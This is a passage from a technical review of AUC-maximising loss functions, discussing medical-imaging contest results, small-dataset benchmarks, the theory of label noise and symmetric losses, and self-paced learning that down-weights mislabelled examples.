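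The baselines were at some disadvantage, however. Yuan and colleagues tuned a regularisation setting for both AUC losses and normalised those losses' scores within each batch, but used one fixed initial learning rate for every method. For focal loss, they tried weighting positives at most three times as heavily as negatives, whereas an AUC loss at 1% prevalence weights them 99 times as heavily. They did not test cross-entropy with that 99-to-one weighting, so class weighting may account for part of the gain.

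Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) prove in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* that the probabilities that minimise focal loss can differ substantially from the true ones. With two classes, the minimiser still increases with η(x), the true probability of the positive class, so the distortion worsens calibration but doesn't lower the best attainable AUC.

#### CheXpert

The CheXpert competition scored models by their mean AUC over five chest conditions, on hidden X-rays from 500 patients. Yuan and colleagues' ensemble won against more than 150 submissions, combining five models per condition to reach a mean AUC of 0.9305. They trained five network designs, using cross-entropy for two passes and then the margin loss for two more.

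The leading cross-entropy entries did almost as well. The second-ranked one scored 0.9299 and another scored 0.9289, while the organisers' baseline scored 0.9065. With 100 positives among 500 patients, roughly the average frequency of a condition in the training data, the standard error at this AUC is about 0.018. Averaging over five conditions reduces it to 0.008 at best, which is still more than ten times the gap between first and second place. An earlier method that used the AUC square loss scored 0.922, below both cross-entropy entries.

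The ranking also combines the effect of the loss with the effects of the networks, the ensemble and the handling of uncertain labels. The compositional-training experiments compared losses more directly on CheXpert, which is not very imbalanced, and two-stage training beat cross-entropy alone by less than one point.

#### Melanoma

For the 2020 melanoma contest, Yuan and colleagues added images from earlier contests and other public sources, which raised the share of positives in training from 1.8% to 7.1%. They compared losses using only EfficientNet-B5 at one image resolution, which isolates the effect of the loss much better than the CheXpert ranking does. The final private ranking used about 70% of the contest's 10,892 test images, chosen by patient.

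On the private images, cross-entropy scored 0.9285 and the margin loss 0.9357, a gain of 0.0072. Averaging predictions over 30 altered copies of each test image, a common technique unrelated to the loss, raised cross-entropy's score by 0.0060. With averaging applied to both, the margin loss led by 0.0048. Adding the patient's age, sex and lesion location raised the margin loss's score by another 0.0030 to 0.9423, and an ensemble of ten models reached 0.9438, which ranked 33rd of 3,314 teams. The winning team scored 0.9490 with an ensemble of 18 models and higher-resolution images.

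Yuan and colleagues report that their best single model beat a similar single model from the winning team by 0.0256. Their cross-entropy model, without the patient information, already beat the winning team's model by 0.0178, so most of the lead came from other parts of their training recipe. After the contest, they got their highest private score, 0.9505, by combining a model trained with the margin loss and one trained with cross-entropy.

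The table gives test AUCs for the three medical tasks on which all four losses were compared using the same network. The last column gives the Hanley–McNeil standard error of the cross-entropy AUC. For melanoma, this error is calculated assuming that the private images have the same 1.8% prevalence as the contest's training images.

| Task | CE | Focal | AUC square | AUC margin | Standard error |
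|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, private images | 0.9285 | 0.9266 | 0.9332 | 0.9357 | 0.015 |
| Mammograms, 13% positive in training | 0.9392 | 0.9495 | 0.9469 | 0.9544 | 0.007 |
| Tumour tissue, 1% positive in training | 0.8394 | 0.8556 | 0.8703 | 0.8896 | 0.002 |

The tissue result is the strongest, with a five-point gain that is far larger than the measurement error. Positives were also rarest in that dataset. On mammograms, focal loss did better than the AUC square loss, and the margin loss beat focal loss by only 0.005. The melanoma gain is about half a standard error, but the comparison is more precise than that suggests because all the models scored the same images.

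All three AUC results also depend on cross-entropy pretraining. On melanoma, training with the AUC losses started from a network trained with cross-entropy for 16 passes through the data, and ran for 35 more. On the other two tasks, five passes of cross-entropy were followed by one AUC pass. The evidence therefore favours AUC training as a finishing step, not as a replacement for cross-entropy. Continuing with cross-entropy for the same extra time would have been a useful control.

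Yuan and colleagues also plot their models' scores on the melanoma training images. The margin loss separates the two classes cleanly, while cross-entropy leaves them more mixed. Yuan and colleagues present the cleaner separation as an advantage, but a model that had memorised its training positives would produce the same plot.

### Small datasets and negative results

Xv and colleagues tested the margin loss on ten datasets, six of them small medical collections. They tuned the learning rate for every method and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives test AUC in percent.

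| Dataset | CE | Focal | AUC margin | Margin with mixup | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 95.57 ± 0.58 | 95.67 ± 0.11 | 94.97 ± 0.85 | 95.74 ± 0.06 | 95.29 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.27 ± 5.30 | 81.98 ± 1.64 | 86.56 ± 0.02 | 87.95 ± 0.39 | 87.05 ± 0.11 |
| STL-10 | 89.94 ± 0.67 | 53.55 ± 0.38 | 95.64 ± 0.51 | 96.84 ± 0.57 | 96.19 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.28 ± 1.66 | 67.35 ± 0.39 | 67.29 ± 0.85 | 69.38 ± 0.49 | 68.76 ± 0.96 |
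| PneumoniaMNIST | 94.35 ± 0.46 | 95.39 ± 1.17 | 96.17 ± 0.06 | 96.71 ± 0.05 | 96.38 ± 0.14 |
| BreastMNIST | 90.10 ± 1.33 | 90.64 ± 0.37 | 91.15 ± 0.48 | 91.85 ± 1.35 | 89.26 ± 1.10 |
| NoduleMNIST3D | 88.62 ± 1.11 | 89.58 ± 0.67 | 89.52 ± 1.89 | 90.39 ± 1.25 | 90.11 ± 0.47 |
| AdrenalMNIST3D | 85.55 ± 1.04 | 82.32 ± 1.39 | 87.36 ± 0.11 | 87.72 ± 0.37 | 86.28 ± 0.30 |
| VesselMNIST3D | 83.32 ± 1.99 | 79.95 ± 1.26 | 84.67 ± 3.80 | 88.44 ± 2.42 | 83.71 ± 1.18 |
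| SynapseMNIST3D | 77.79 ± 4.81 | 76.15 ± 1.47 | 80.15 ± 4.82 | 83.49 ± 7.75 | 72.44 ± 1.02 |

The margin loss beat cross-entropy on nine of the ten datasets, but the gap exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations on only five. Focal loss beat the margin loss on three datasets. On STL-10, focal loss scored close to chance, which suggests that training failed there and that the focal baseline needed more tuning than it got.

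Compositional training did best on every dataset in the paper that introduced it, but it scored below cross-entropy on cats and dogs, BreastMNIST and SynapseMNIST3D. The gap on SynapseMNIST3D was more than five points. Even that gap is uncertain, because there were three runs and cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, but it shows that the method's lead does not carry over to every small dataset.

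Xv and colleagues propose mixup as a remedy for overfitting. It trains the model on blends of two examples, so a blend of 70% of a positive image and 30% of a negative one gets the label 0.7. The margin loss cannot use this label directly because it computes the mean score of each class separately. Xv and colleagues therefore replace the class means and variances with weighted ones, in which this blend counts with weight 0.7 among the positives and 0.3 among the negatives.

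Adding mixup to the margin loss improved results on all ten datasets, by 0.4 to 3.8 points, which suggests that overfitting was limiting performance. But mixup is also common with cross-entropy, and the comparison includes no cross-entropy model trained with it. The table therefore overstates the lead of AUC training with mixup over a well-tuned baseline.

On text, AUC losses seem to do better than cross-entropy when the training set is small. In *Robust Educational Dialogue Act Classifiers with Low-Resource and Imbalanced Datasets*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort sentences from tutoring sessions into 31 types, such as positive feedback. They trained on 25 to 800 sentences with ten random seeds. With up to 400 sentences, the margin loss and compositional training generally beat cross-entropy, and the gap was widest at 100. At 800, compositional training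 still had the best average.

The evaluation used F1, which combines precision and recall, and Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. Both depend on the final choice of class as well as on the ranking, so the result does not show that AUC itself improved. With 25 training sentences and 31 types, at least six types have no training example.

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *AUC Maximization for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, report similar gains in finding names in text, where up to 99% of the words belong to no name. Their method also splits the usual three-way tagging task into two yes-or-no tasks, so a comparison with ordinary cross-entropy tagging doesn't isolate the effect of AUC maximisation.

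A gain in AUC may also come from a part of the ROC curve that does not matter for the application. Maximising full AUC does not guarantee a high partial AUC, so *DACTYL* (2025), a project on detecting AI-generated text, evaluates its detectors by two-way partial AUC and trains them with a loss designed for that measure.

### Batch composition and regularisation

*Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* compares ten AUC losses on six image datasets and six molecule datasets, in 14,400 runs. No loss was clearly best, but those built from the class means and variances, such as the AUC margin loss, beat pairwise losses on most datasets. Although the paper has no cross-entropy baseline, it shows how much the training settings matter. The table gives the effect of changing one setting while always using the square loss computed from class means and variances.

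| Setting | Dataset | Test AUC before | Test AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives per batch, from the natural 1.8% to 5% | Melanoma | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Output layer, from raw scores to a sigmoid | CIFAR-10 | 0.781 | 0.908 |
| Optimiser, from Adam to plain gradient steps | CIFAR-10 | 0.845 | 0.910 |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier parameters, from none to strong | STL-10 | 0.676 | 0.808 |
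| The same penalty | MUV molecules, 0.2% positive | 0.702 | 0.631 |

Several of these changes are larger than the average gain of the margin loss over cross-entropy in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The MUV result is much less certain than the others because its test set has about three positives.

The best share of positives in each batch varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, with about 2,800 training positives, AUC was highest when a quarter or half of each batch was positive. On melanoma, with about 540, AUC was 0.835 at 5% positives and 0.810 at 50%. The number of distinct positives is a more likely explanation for this difference than the benchmark's suggestion that oversampling helps most on balanced test data, because the balance of the test data does not by itself affect AUC. When there are few positives, oversampling repeats each one more often.

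The benchmark treats the pairwise square loss and the version computed from class means and variances as equivalent, but they gave different results when trained with the same settings. On STL-10, with a quarter of each batch positive, the pairwise version reached 0.771 (standard deviation 0.022) and the other reached 0.684 (standard deviation 0.131). Adding the strong penalty brought both to about 0.81.

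## What mislabelled examples do to the AUC objective

The comparisons so far assumed that every label was correct, but even expert annotators make mistakes. If the mistakes are random within each class, they lower the measured AUC but do not change which ranking is best. This result assumes unlimited data, and it is little help with a large network that can memorise the wrong labels.

### The noisy AUC of a given scorer

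Labels are contaminated when the examples labelled positive and those labelled negative are each a mixture of the two true classes. The purity π is the share of true positives among the examples labelled positive, and π′ is their share among those labelled negative. Perfect labels have π = 1 and π′ = 0, and labels carry some information as long as π is larger than π′.

The mislabelled positives must also be a random sample of all true positives, and the mislabelled negatives a random sample of all true negatives. Flipping each positive label with one fixed probability and each negative label with another produces this kind of noise.

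Let A be the clean AUC of a scorer f, meaning its AUC on correct labels. If we draw one example labelled positive and one labelled negative, their true classes can combine in four ways. The last column gives the share of each combination for π = 0.65 and π′ = 0.45.

| True class of the one labelled positive | True class of the one labelled negative | Chance that the one labelled positive scores higher | Share of pairs | Share in the example |
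|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | A | π(1 − π′) | 0.3575 |
| Negative | Positive | 1 − A | (1 − π)π′ | 0.1575 |
| Positive | Positive | ½ | ππ′ | 0.2925 |
| Negative | Negative | ½ | (1 − π)(1 − π′) | 0.1925 |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding up gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} = (\pi - \pi')\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{1 - \pi + \pi'}{2}.$$

The same equation can be rewritten as noisy AUC − ½ = (π − π′)(clean AUC − ½). Label noise therefore multiplies the AUC's distance from chance by π − π′, which shrinks as the labels get noisier. In the example this factor is 0.2, so a clean AUC of 0.95 becomes a noisy AUC of 0.59, and a perfect ranking reaches only 0.60.

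Because the factor is positive, any change that raises the clean AUC also raises the noisy one, so the same ranking maximises both. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* by writing AUC as an average of balanced error rates over many thresholds. The balanced error rate is the average of the two classes' error rates, and label noise moves it towards ½ in the same way.

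Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on a threshold, which label noise can shift. If 40% of positives are mislabelled as negative and no negatives are mislabelled, the threshold on the noisy probability that maximises clean accuracy is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and a learner needs to know the flip rates to find it. Menon and colleagues show that, among measures with a single best threshold, only the balanced error rate lets a learner find that threshold from noisy data alone, whatever the noise.

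A mislabelled test set has the same effect on evaluation. With the purities in the example, two models with clean AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93 have noisy AUCs of 0.590 and 0.586. On a test set with 1,000 examples of each label, the Hanley–McNeil standard error of each noisy AUC is about 0.013, three times the gap between them. The better model still has the higher noisy AUC on average, but detecting the difference takes at least 25 times as many examples as it would with correct labels.

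### Cross-entropy has the same protection

The invariance is sometimes an argument for training on AUC, but it gives no advantage over cross-entropy. Let r(x) be how many times more common an input x is among true positives than among true negatives. The odds that x carries a positive label are then proportional to

$$\frac{\pi\, r(x) + 1 - \pi}{\pi'\, r(x) + 1 - \pi'},$$

which increases with r(x) whenever π is larger than π′. The noisy probability therefore ranks inputs exactly as the true probability η does. Cross-entropy recovers the noisy probability when data are unlimited and the model unrestricted, so it recovers the best ranking too. Menon and colleagues extend Agarwal's regret bound to this case. The only changes are that the share of examples labelled positive replaces the prevalence and that the bound gains a factor of 1/(π − π′).

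The formula also shows why label noise makes the ranking harder to learn. With equal numbers of each label and the purities in the example, the noisy probability ranges only from 0.39, for inputs that are certainly negative, to 0.59, for inputs that are certainly positive. The model has to learn the whole ranking from differences within this range.

The ends of the band can be used to estimate the purities π and π′ if some inputs are certain to be positive and others certain to be negative. Without such an assumption, nobody can recover π and π′ from noisy data. Even good estimates help little in correcting a measured AUC, because the correction divides by π − π′, and dividing by 0.2, for example, multiplies the sampling error by five.

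### Other problems with the same form

*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that several problems that seem unrelated to wrong labels fit the same equation. In positive-unlabelled learning, for example, some positives are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. Treating the unlabelled examples as negatives gives π = 1 and π′ = p, so the signal is 1 − p. At 1% prevalence, this reduces the signal by only 1%, so the shortcut is far safer for rare positives than it sounds.

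In multi-instance learning, a label covers a group of examples and is positive if at least one member is. If each example takes its group's label, π′ = 0 because negative groups contain no positives, and π is the share of true positives in the positive groups. If one image patch in twenty from positive scans shows the disease, the signal π − π′ is 0.05.

*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) describes a text application in which a user supplies a few keywords and a crude similarity score splits unlabelled documents into a likely-positive and a likely-negative set. In principle, AUC training on the two sets works even if the split is poor, as long as the likely-positive set has a larger share of positives. A better split still helps, because the paper's bound on the excess risk is proportional to 1/(π − π′), where π and π′ are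 the shares of positives in the likely-positive and likely-negative sets.

### Why a little noise is severe when positives are rare

In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 positives, mislabelling 1% of the negatives as positive adds 99 negatives to the 100 true positives. The fraction of true positives among examples labelled positive, π, falls to 0.503, while the fraction among those labelled negative, π′, stays at 0. This halves the AUC's excess over 0.5, so a clean AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.73 on the noisy labels. With 5,000 examples in each class, the same 1% error rate would give a π of 0.99 and a measured AUC of 0.946.

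The signal halves when the error rate among negatives is about equal to the prevalence, so at a prevalence of 0.1%, mislabelling 0.1% of the negatives would be enough. On the 2020 melanoma training data, mislabelling 1% of the benign images as malignant would add 325 false melanomas to the 584 real ones, giving a purity of 0.64.

Labelling positives as negatives hardly affects the signal. If annotators miss half of the 100 positives, π stays at 1, π′ rises to only 0.005, and a clean AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.948. The drawback is that only 50 labelled positives remain.

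Xie and colleagues' bound on the excess AUC risk puts the two kinds of mistake on one scale. It is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\pi-\pi'}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}},$$

where n₊ and n₋ count the examples with each label. The expression is 0.100 for the correctly labelled data. It is 0.142 when 1% of the negatives carry a positive label, and it is also 0.142 when half the positives are missing. By this measure, one wrong label in a hundred negatives is as harmful as losing every second positive. The bound itself is far too loose to predict an AUC at these sample sizes, so only the comparison is informative.

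Its proof also has a gap. The proof relies on the noisy-AUC equation, which carries over to a surrogate loss only if the loss is symmetric, yet Xie and colleagues say the proof covers the squared and exponential losses, which are not symmetric. The 2021 bound from Charoenphakdee and colleagues depends on the signal in the same way and assumes a symmetric loss throughout.

Class weighting gives the false positives more weight in the loss. In the example they are 1% of the data and start with about 1% of the total weight under unweighted cross-entropy. An AUC loss gives the examples labelled positive half of the total weight, so the false positives start with a quarter of it. The weight of the true positives rises by the same factor, so the balance between right and wrong labels among the positives doesn't change. But memorising each of the 99 false positives now reduces a large network's loss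 much more.

### What happens to a surrogate loss

The noisy-AUC equation describes the 0-1 loss. With a surrogate, the wrong labels no longer cancel so neatly.

Suppose that a true positive scores higher than a true negative by a margin m. If both labels are right, the loss pushes the two scores apart with weight w(m). If both are wrong, it pushes them together with weight w(−m). For the squared-hinge loss at m = 3, these weights are 0 and 8, so correct labels no longer push the scores apart, but wrong labels still push them together strongly. With the purities in the example, the scores stop separating where 0.3575 w(m) equals 0.1575 w(−m), which is at a margin of 0.39 for the square and squared-hinge losses and 0.82 for the logistic loss.

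Mislabelling also creates pairs in which both examples belong to the same true class, so neither should rank above the other. Each order is equally common, so the average loss at a score difference of m is half of ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m). For a convex loss, this is smallest at m = 0, so the noise pushes scores within each class towards ties.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues put these effects into one formula in their 2019 paper. Write γ(x, x′) for ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m), where m is now f(x) − f(x′), and R for the clean surrogate risk. Then

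$$R_{\text{noisy}} = (\pi-\pi')R + (1-\pi)\pi'\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma(x_+,x_-)] + \frac{\pi\pi'}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma(x_+,x_+')] + \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\pi')}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma(x_-,x_-')].$$

The last three terms are the excess. If the loss is symmetric, γ is a constant K and the formula reduces to

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = (\pi-\pi')R + K\,\frac{1-\pi+\pi'}{2}.$$

The noisy and clean risks then have the same minimiser for any model, and the purities don't need to be estimated. The expected gradient on noisy data is exactly π − π′ times the clean gradient, so noise slows training without changing its expected direction. With other losses, the excess terms move the minimum. When π = 1, as in positive-unlabelled learning, Sakai and colleagues' method keeps a convex loss and cancels the excess, but needs an estimate of π′.

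Label noise can change the scores that minimise a loss without changing their order. The logistic and squared-hinge losses are AUC-consistent, so in the ideal case minimising either one on noisy labels maximises the noisy AUC, which also maximises the clean AUC. Symmetry of the loss therefore matters in theory only when the model is restricted or the loss is inconsistent, as hinge is.

Substituting the square loss, (1 − m)², into the formula shows that noise changes the weight on the variance of the positives' scores from 1 to π + π′, and the weight on the variance of the negatives' scores from 1 to 2 − π − π′. The remaining terms depend only on the gap between the class means, so for a linear model the ranking changes only through the ratio of the two weights. At π = 0.65 and π′ = 0.45, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9, which should barely matter. In the rare-positive example they are 0.5 and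 1.5, so the loss penalises spread among the negatives three times as heavily as spread among the positives. The ranking can then change noticeably if the two classes have differently shaped distributions.

### Experiments with symmetric losses

The 2019 experiments tested the theory on nine small tabular datasets. Each training set had 500 examples labelled positive and 500 labelled negative, and the test labels were correct. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units 20 times per setting, each time for 100 passes through the data.

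One study compared the sigmoid loss with the unhinged loss, ℓ(m) = 1 − m. The unhinged loss equals GRPO's linear loss up to a constant. It is symmetric and convex but has no lower bound.

Their own barrier hinge loss is a repair for that. With adjustable constants b > 1 and r > 0, it is

$$\ell(m) = \max\big(-b(r+m)+r,\; b(m-r),\; r-m\big).$$

The barrier hinge loss equals r − m for margins m between −r and r, so it is linear and symmetric there. Above r, and from just below −r downwards, it increases with a much steeper slope b, which keeps the margins inside the symmetric region. The loss is convex and never negative, and it is not symmetric at the extremes because no loss can have all three properties everywhere. Charoenphakdee and colleagues used r = 50 and b = 200 on every dataset.

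The table gives mean test AUC in percent on spambase, a dataset of emails, and on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and horses. The noisy columns have π = 0.65 and π′ = 0.45. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a convolutional network, 4,540 images with each label and ten runs.

| Loss | Spambase, clean | Spambase, noisy | Photographs, clean | Photographs, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinged | 93.7 | 90.9 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
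| Sigmoid | 95.9 | 86.0 | 98.9 | 65.9 |
| Barrier hinge | 94.4 | 86.8 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| Logistic | 96.4 | 79.2 | 98.9 | 65.3 |
| Hinge | 97.0 | 77.7 | 98.9 | 65.0 |
| Square | 96.8 | 73.6 | 98.7 | 65.0 |

On spambase, the results match the theory. The three losses built around symmetry dropped 3 to 10 points under label noise, while the others dropped 17 to 23. The savage loss, which is bounded but not symmetric, scored 80.1 on the noisy data, close to logistic, so limiting the loss from any one pair is not enough to protect against noise. Symmetry hurt performance on correct labels, where the hinge loss beat the symmetric unhinged loss by 3 points on spambase and by more than 7 on susy, a physics dataset.

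I doubt that the moved minimum explains most of the spambase gap, given how little the square loss's variance weights change at these purities.

The network has about 29,000 weights and only 1,000 training examples, so it can also memorise individual wrong labels. On the phoneme dataset, where the network is much smaller because there are only five input features, the unhinged loss beat the square loss by only 3 points at the same noise level.

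The photographs give stronger evidence for memorisation. The sigmoid loss is symmetric everywhere, yet its AUC fell from 98.9 with correct labels to 65.9 with noisy ones, no better than the logistic loss. Its AUC also dropped during training, though more slowly than with the non-symmetric losses. The unhinged loss scored below 80 even with correct labels, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues tentatively attribute to its lack of a lower bound. Only the barrier hinge loss did well with both correct and noisy labels.

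One plausible reason barrier hinge tolerates mislabelled examples is that it gives every pair inside its wide linear region the same weight, with no extra weight for pairs the model ranks wrongly. Chen and colleagues saw this as hinge's weakness on correct labels, but it protects the model when many of those pairs only appear misranked because their labels are wrong. If so, the width of the region may matter more than the barriers. An ordinary hinge loss with a target margin of 50 is identical to barrier hinge between −50 and 50, but the experiments included hinge only with a target of 1.

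Xie and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They trained a small convolutional network to separate animals from other objects, tuned the competing methods, and averaged ten runs. The table gives test AUC in percent when the same share of labels is wrong in both classes. The ramp loss is a symmetric loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from −1 to 1.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Hinge | Barrier hinge | Ramp | Unhinged |
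|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 92.8 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 91.3 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 88.2 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 85.4 | 78.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 82.0 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 76.4 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 61.5 |

Noise barely changes barrier hinge's score, but that score starts so far below plain hinge's that plain hinge wins in 16 of the 18 noise settings on these two datasets, including those where the two classes have different error rates. With 40% of labels wrong, the signal is 0.2, the same as in the aeroplane and horse experiment, but hinge reaches 88.2 instead of 65.0. The task is different and probably has several times as many images, which makes the noise easier to average out. Barrier hinge looks like a sensible choice for small, very noisy datasets and a poor default elsewhere.

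The two labels were equally common in the 2019 experiments, and the classes in CIFAR-10's animal task are close to balanced. Neither set of results therefore covers the case where positives are rare, in which a small rate of label errors does the most damage.

### Memorisation and the ceiling on noisy AUC

The noisy-AUC equation holds for a scorer that does not depend on the particular labels it is measured on, but a trained network depends on its training labels. No fixed ranking can have an expected noisy AUC above (1 + π − π′)/2, which is 0.60 at π = 0.65 and π′ = 0.45, and 0.75 in the rare-positive example. A network with enough parameters can still reach 1.0 on its training data by learning which examples are labelled positive. If the purities are roughly known, a training AUC well above the ceiling means that the model has memorised wrong labels.

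A symmetric loss does not prevent this. The theorem shows that the expected losses under clean and noisy labels have the same minimiser, but the loss on a finite sample has a different one. Stopping training early is an obvious defence. A noisy validation set can be used to choose the stopping point because it ranks models correctly on average, but label noise also multiplies the AUC differences between models by π − π′ on that set.

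### When the mistakes depend on the input

Labelling mistakes are rarely random within a class. Suppose that moles of one type have a 0.10 probability of being melanoma, and that 30% of the benign ones are labelled malignant because they look alarming. The probability of a malignant label for this type is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. For a second type with a true probability of 0.30 and no wrong labels, it stays at 0.30. Maximising AUC on these labels favours ranking the first type above the second, which is the wrong order, and collecting more data only makes this mistake more certain.

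Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out when the order survives. If ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) are the probabilities that a positive and a negative at x get the wrong label, the noisy probability is

$$\bar\eta(x) = (1-\rho_+(x))\,\eta(x) + \rho_-(x)\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

They prove that this ranks inputs as η does if the two error probabilities always add up to less than 1 and three conditions hold. First, both probabilities must depend on x only through a score that orders inputs as η does. Second, both must be highest where η is near one half and decrease on either side. Third, ρ₊ − ρ₋ must not increase with η. These conditions are reasonable for human annotators who err mostly on ambiguous cases. The alarming moles violate them because their error rate is high where η is low.

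Label noise can change the ranking that maximises AUC without changing the most accurate classifier. This can happen when the probability of a wrong label varies between inputs but, at each input, is the same for both classes and below one half. For example, an input with η = 0.9 and an error probability of 0.4 has a 0.58 probability of being labelled positive, while one with η = 0.7 and an error probability of 0.05 has a 0.68 probability. The noise reverses their order, but both probabilities stay above one half, so the most accurate classifier still predicts positive for both. Menon and colleagues prove that such noise never changes the most accurate classifier, and that the excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the excess on noisy labels, where ρ is the largest error probability. This guarantee is of little use when positives are rare, because η may be below one half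 almost everywhere and the most accurate classifier may then find almost no positives.

The same difficulty affects positive-unlabelled data when some positives are more likely than others to be labelled, for example when doctors record only the obvious cases. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) handles this by estimating each input's labelling probability and rewriting the AUC objective in terms of it. The experiments add random errors to the estimate, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. Performance tended to fall as the errors grew, but on several datasets the drop was small, and the method often still worked well at 0.15. Errors with a mean of zero are easier to handle because they partly cancel across examples, whereas an estimate that is consistently too high for one group of patients would push that whole group up or down the ranking.

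## Methods that discard or down-weight suspect examples

A model scores an example by its content, so a mislabelled example usually lands at the wrong end of the ranking for its class. For instance, a negative mislabelled as positive scores low among the positives, so many of its pairs look like ranking errors. Several methods use this to find suspect examples and remove them or give them less weight. Chen and colleagues instead recommend a loss that gives the worst-ranked pairs the most weight, because they found that training stalls less with it.

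### Severe errors and wrong labels

A ranking error is weak evidence of a wrong label early in training and strong evidence later. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 true positives and 99 mislabelled negatives carry a positive label. If the model has reached a clean AUC of 0.95, a true positive scores below a random negative 5% of the time, and a mislabelled negative does so 50% of the time. Since the two kinds are about equally common, about 91% of the misranked pairs contain a wrong label. For an untrained model with an AUC of 0.5, the figure is 50%, the same as the share of wrong labels among the examples labelled positive.

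The conflict between the two pieces of advice is an inference from separate lines of work. Chen and colleagues added no noise to their benchmark labels, and the studies of noisy labels mostly compare their methods with the hinge loss, not squared-hinge. The closest thing to a test is a 2019 experiment by Charoenphakdee and colleagues. On emails, label noise reduced AUC more for the square loss, whose weights keep growing with the severity of an error, than for the hinge and logistic losses, whose weights are constant or level off. On photographs, the three did about equally badly.

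*DRAUC* (2023) studies training on inputs altered to make the ranking as bad as possible. It concludes on theoretical grounds that altering them without regard to class may introduce heavy label noise, so it handles the alterations for positives and negatives separately.

If wrong labels cause most of the severe errors only after the model has learned to rank well, it might make sense to weight those errors heavily early in training and discard or down-weight them later. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the two label-noise studies described next tried that schedule.

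### Admitting examples by their loss

Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010, trains first on examples with small losses and adds harder ones gradually. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Self-Paced Learning for AUC Maximization*, adapted it to pairs. Each positive i has a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1, and each negative j has a weight $u_j$. Training minimises

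$$\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j} v_i u_j \max(0,\,1-m_{ij}) \;-\; \lambda(\bar v+\bar u) \;+\; \mu(\bar v-\bar u)^2,$$

plus a penalty on large model parameters. Here $\bar v$ and $\bar u$ are the average weights of the two classes. The first term is the hinge loss on the admitted pairs. The second rewards admitting examples, and the third penalises admitting a larger share of one class than of the other.

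Without the third term, a positive gets weight 1 if its average loss against the admitted negatives is below λ, and weight 0 otherwise. That average still divides by the total number of negatives, so excluding examples of one class lowers the measured losses of the other. In the seven-example dataset with λ = 0.7, the positive at 0.4 has a loss of 0.9, so the method excludes it. The negative at 0.6 also had a loss of 0.9, but without that positive its loss falls to 0.5, so the method keeps it. The method ends up with two of the three positives and all four negatives, but in a bad case it can exclude a whole class.

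With the balance term, the cutoff for the k-th easiest positive becomes roughly

$$\lambda + 2\mu\left(\bar u - \frac{k}{n_+}\right),$$

so it is higher than λ while positives lag behind negatives and lower once they are ahead. Examples near the cutoff get a fractional weight. With μ = 0.7, the seven-example dataset settles at a weight of 1/2 for the positive at 0.4 and 1/3 for the negative at 0.6. Both classes then keep 5/6 of their total weight.

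The algorithm alternates between weights and model:

1. Train briefly on a small number of examples to get a starting model.
2. Hold the model fixed and update the weights of the positives and negatives in turn until they settle.
3. Hold the weights fixed and train the model on random pairs of admitted examples.
4. Raise λ, up to a maximum, and return to step 2.

In the experiments, training started with about half of the examples. Gu and colleagues prove that the weights and the whole procedure converge, provided that step 3 never increases the objective. The proof does not show that the admitted examples are correctly labelled; that conclusion depends on the assumption that wrong labels cause large losses.

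The table gives mean test AUC over ten runs for the same eight-layer network. The first number in each cell comes from training on all examples and the second from self-paced training.

| Dataset | Positives | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rcv1 | 48% | 0.990 / 0.993 | 0.983 / 0.991 | 0.962 / 0.985 | 0.862 / 0.945 |
| a9a | 24% | 0.908 / 0.927 | 0.886 / 0.914 | 0.837 / 0.894 | 0.811 / 0.883 |
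| skin_nonskin | 21% | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.961 / 0.979 | 0.917 / 0.944 | 0.819 / 0.912 |
| cod-rna | 33% | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.975 / 0.990 | 0.922 / 0.956 | 0.781 / 0.874 |

The average gain rose from 0.006 without added noise to 0.017, 0.035 and 0.085 as more labels were wrong. Gu and colleagues also added examples built by a poisoning attack, which makes training data that damages a model. The average gain was 0.029 with 10% poisoned examples and 0.069 with 30%.

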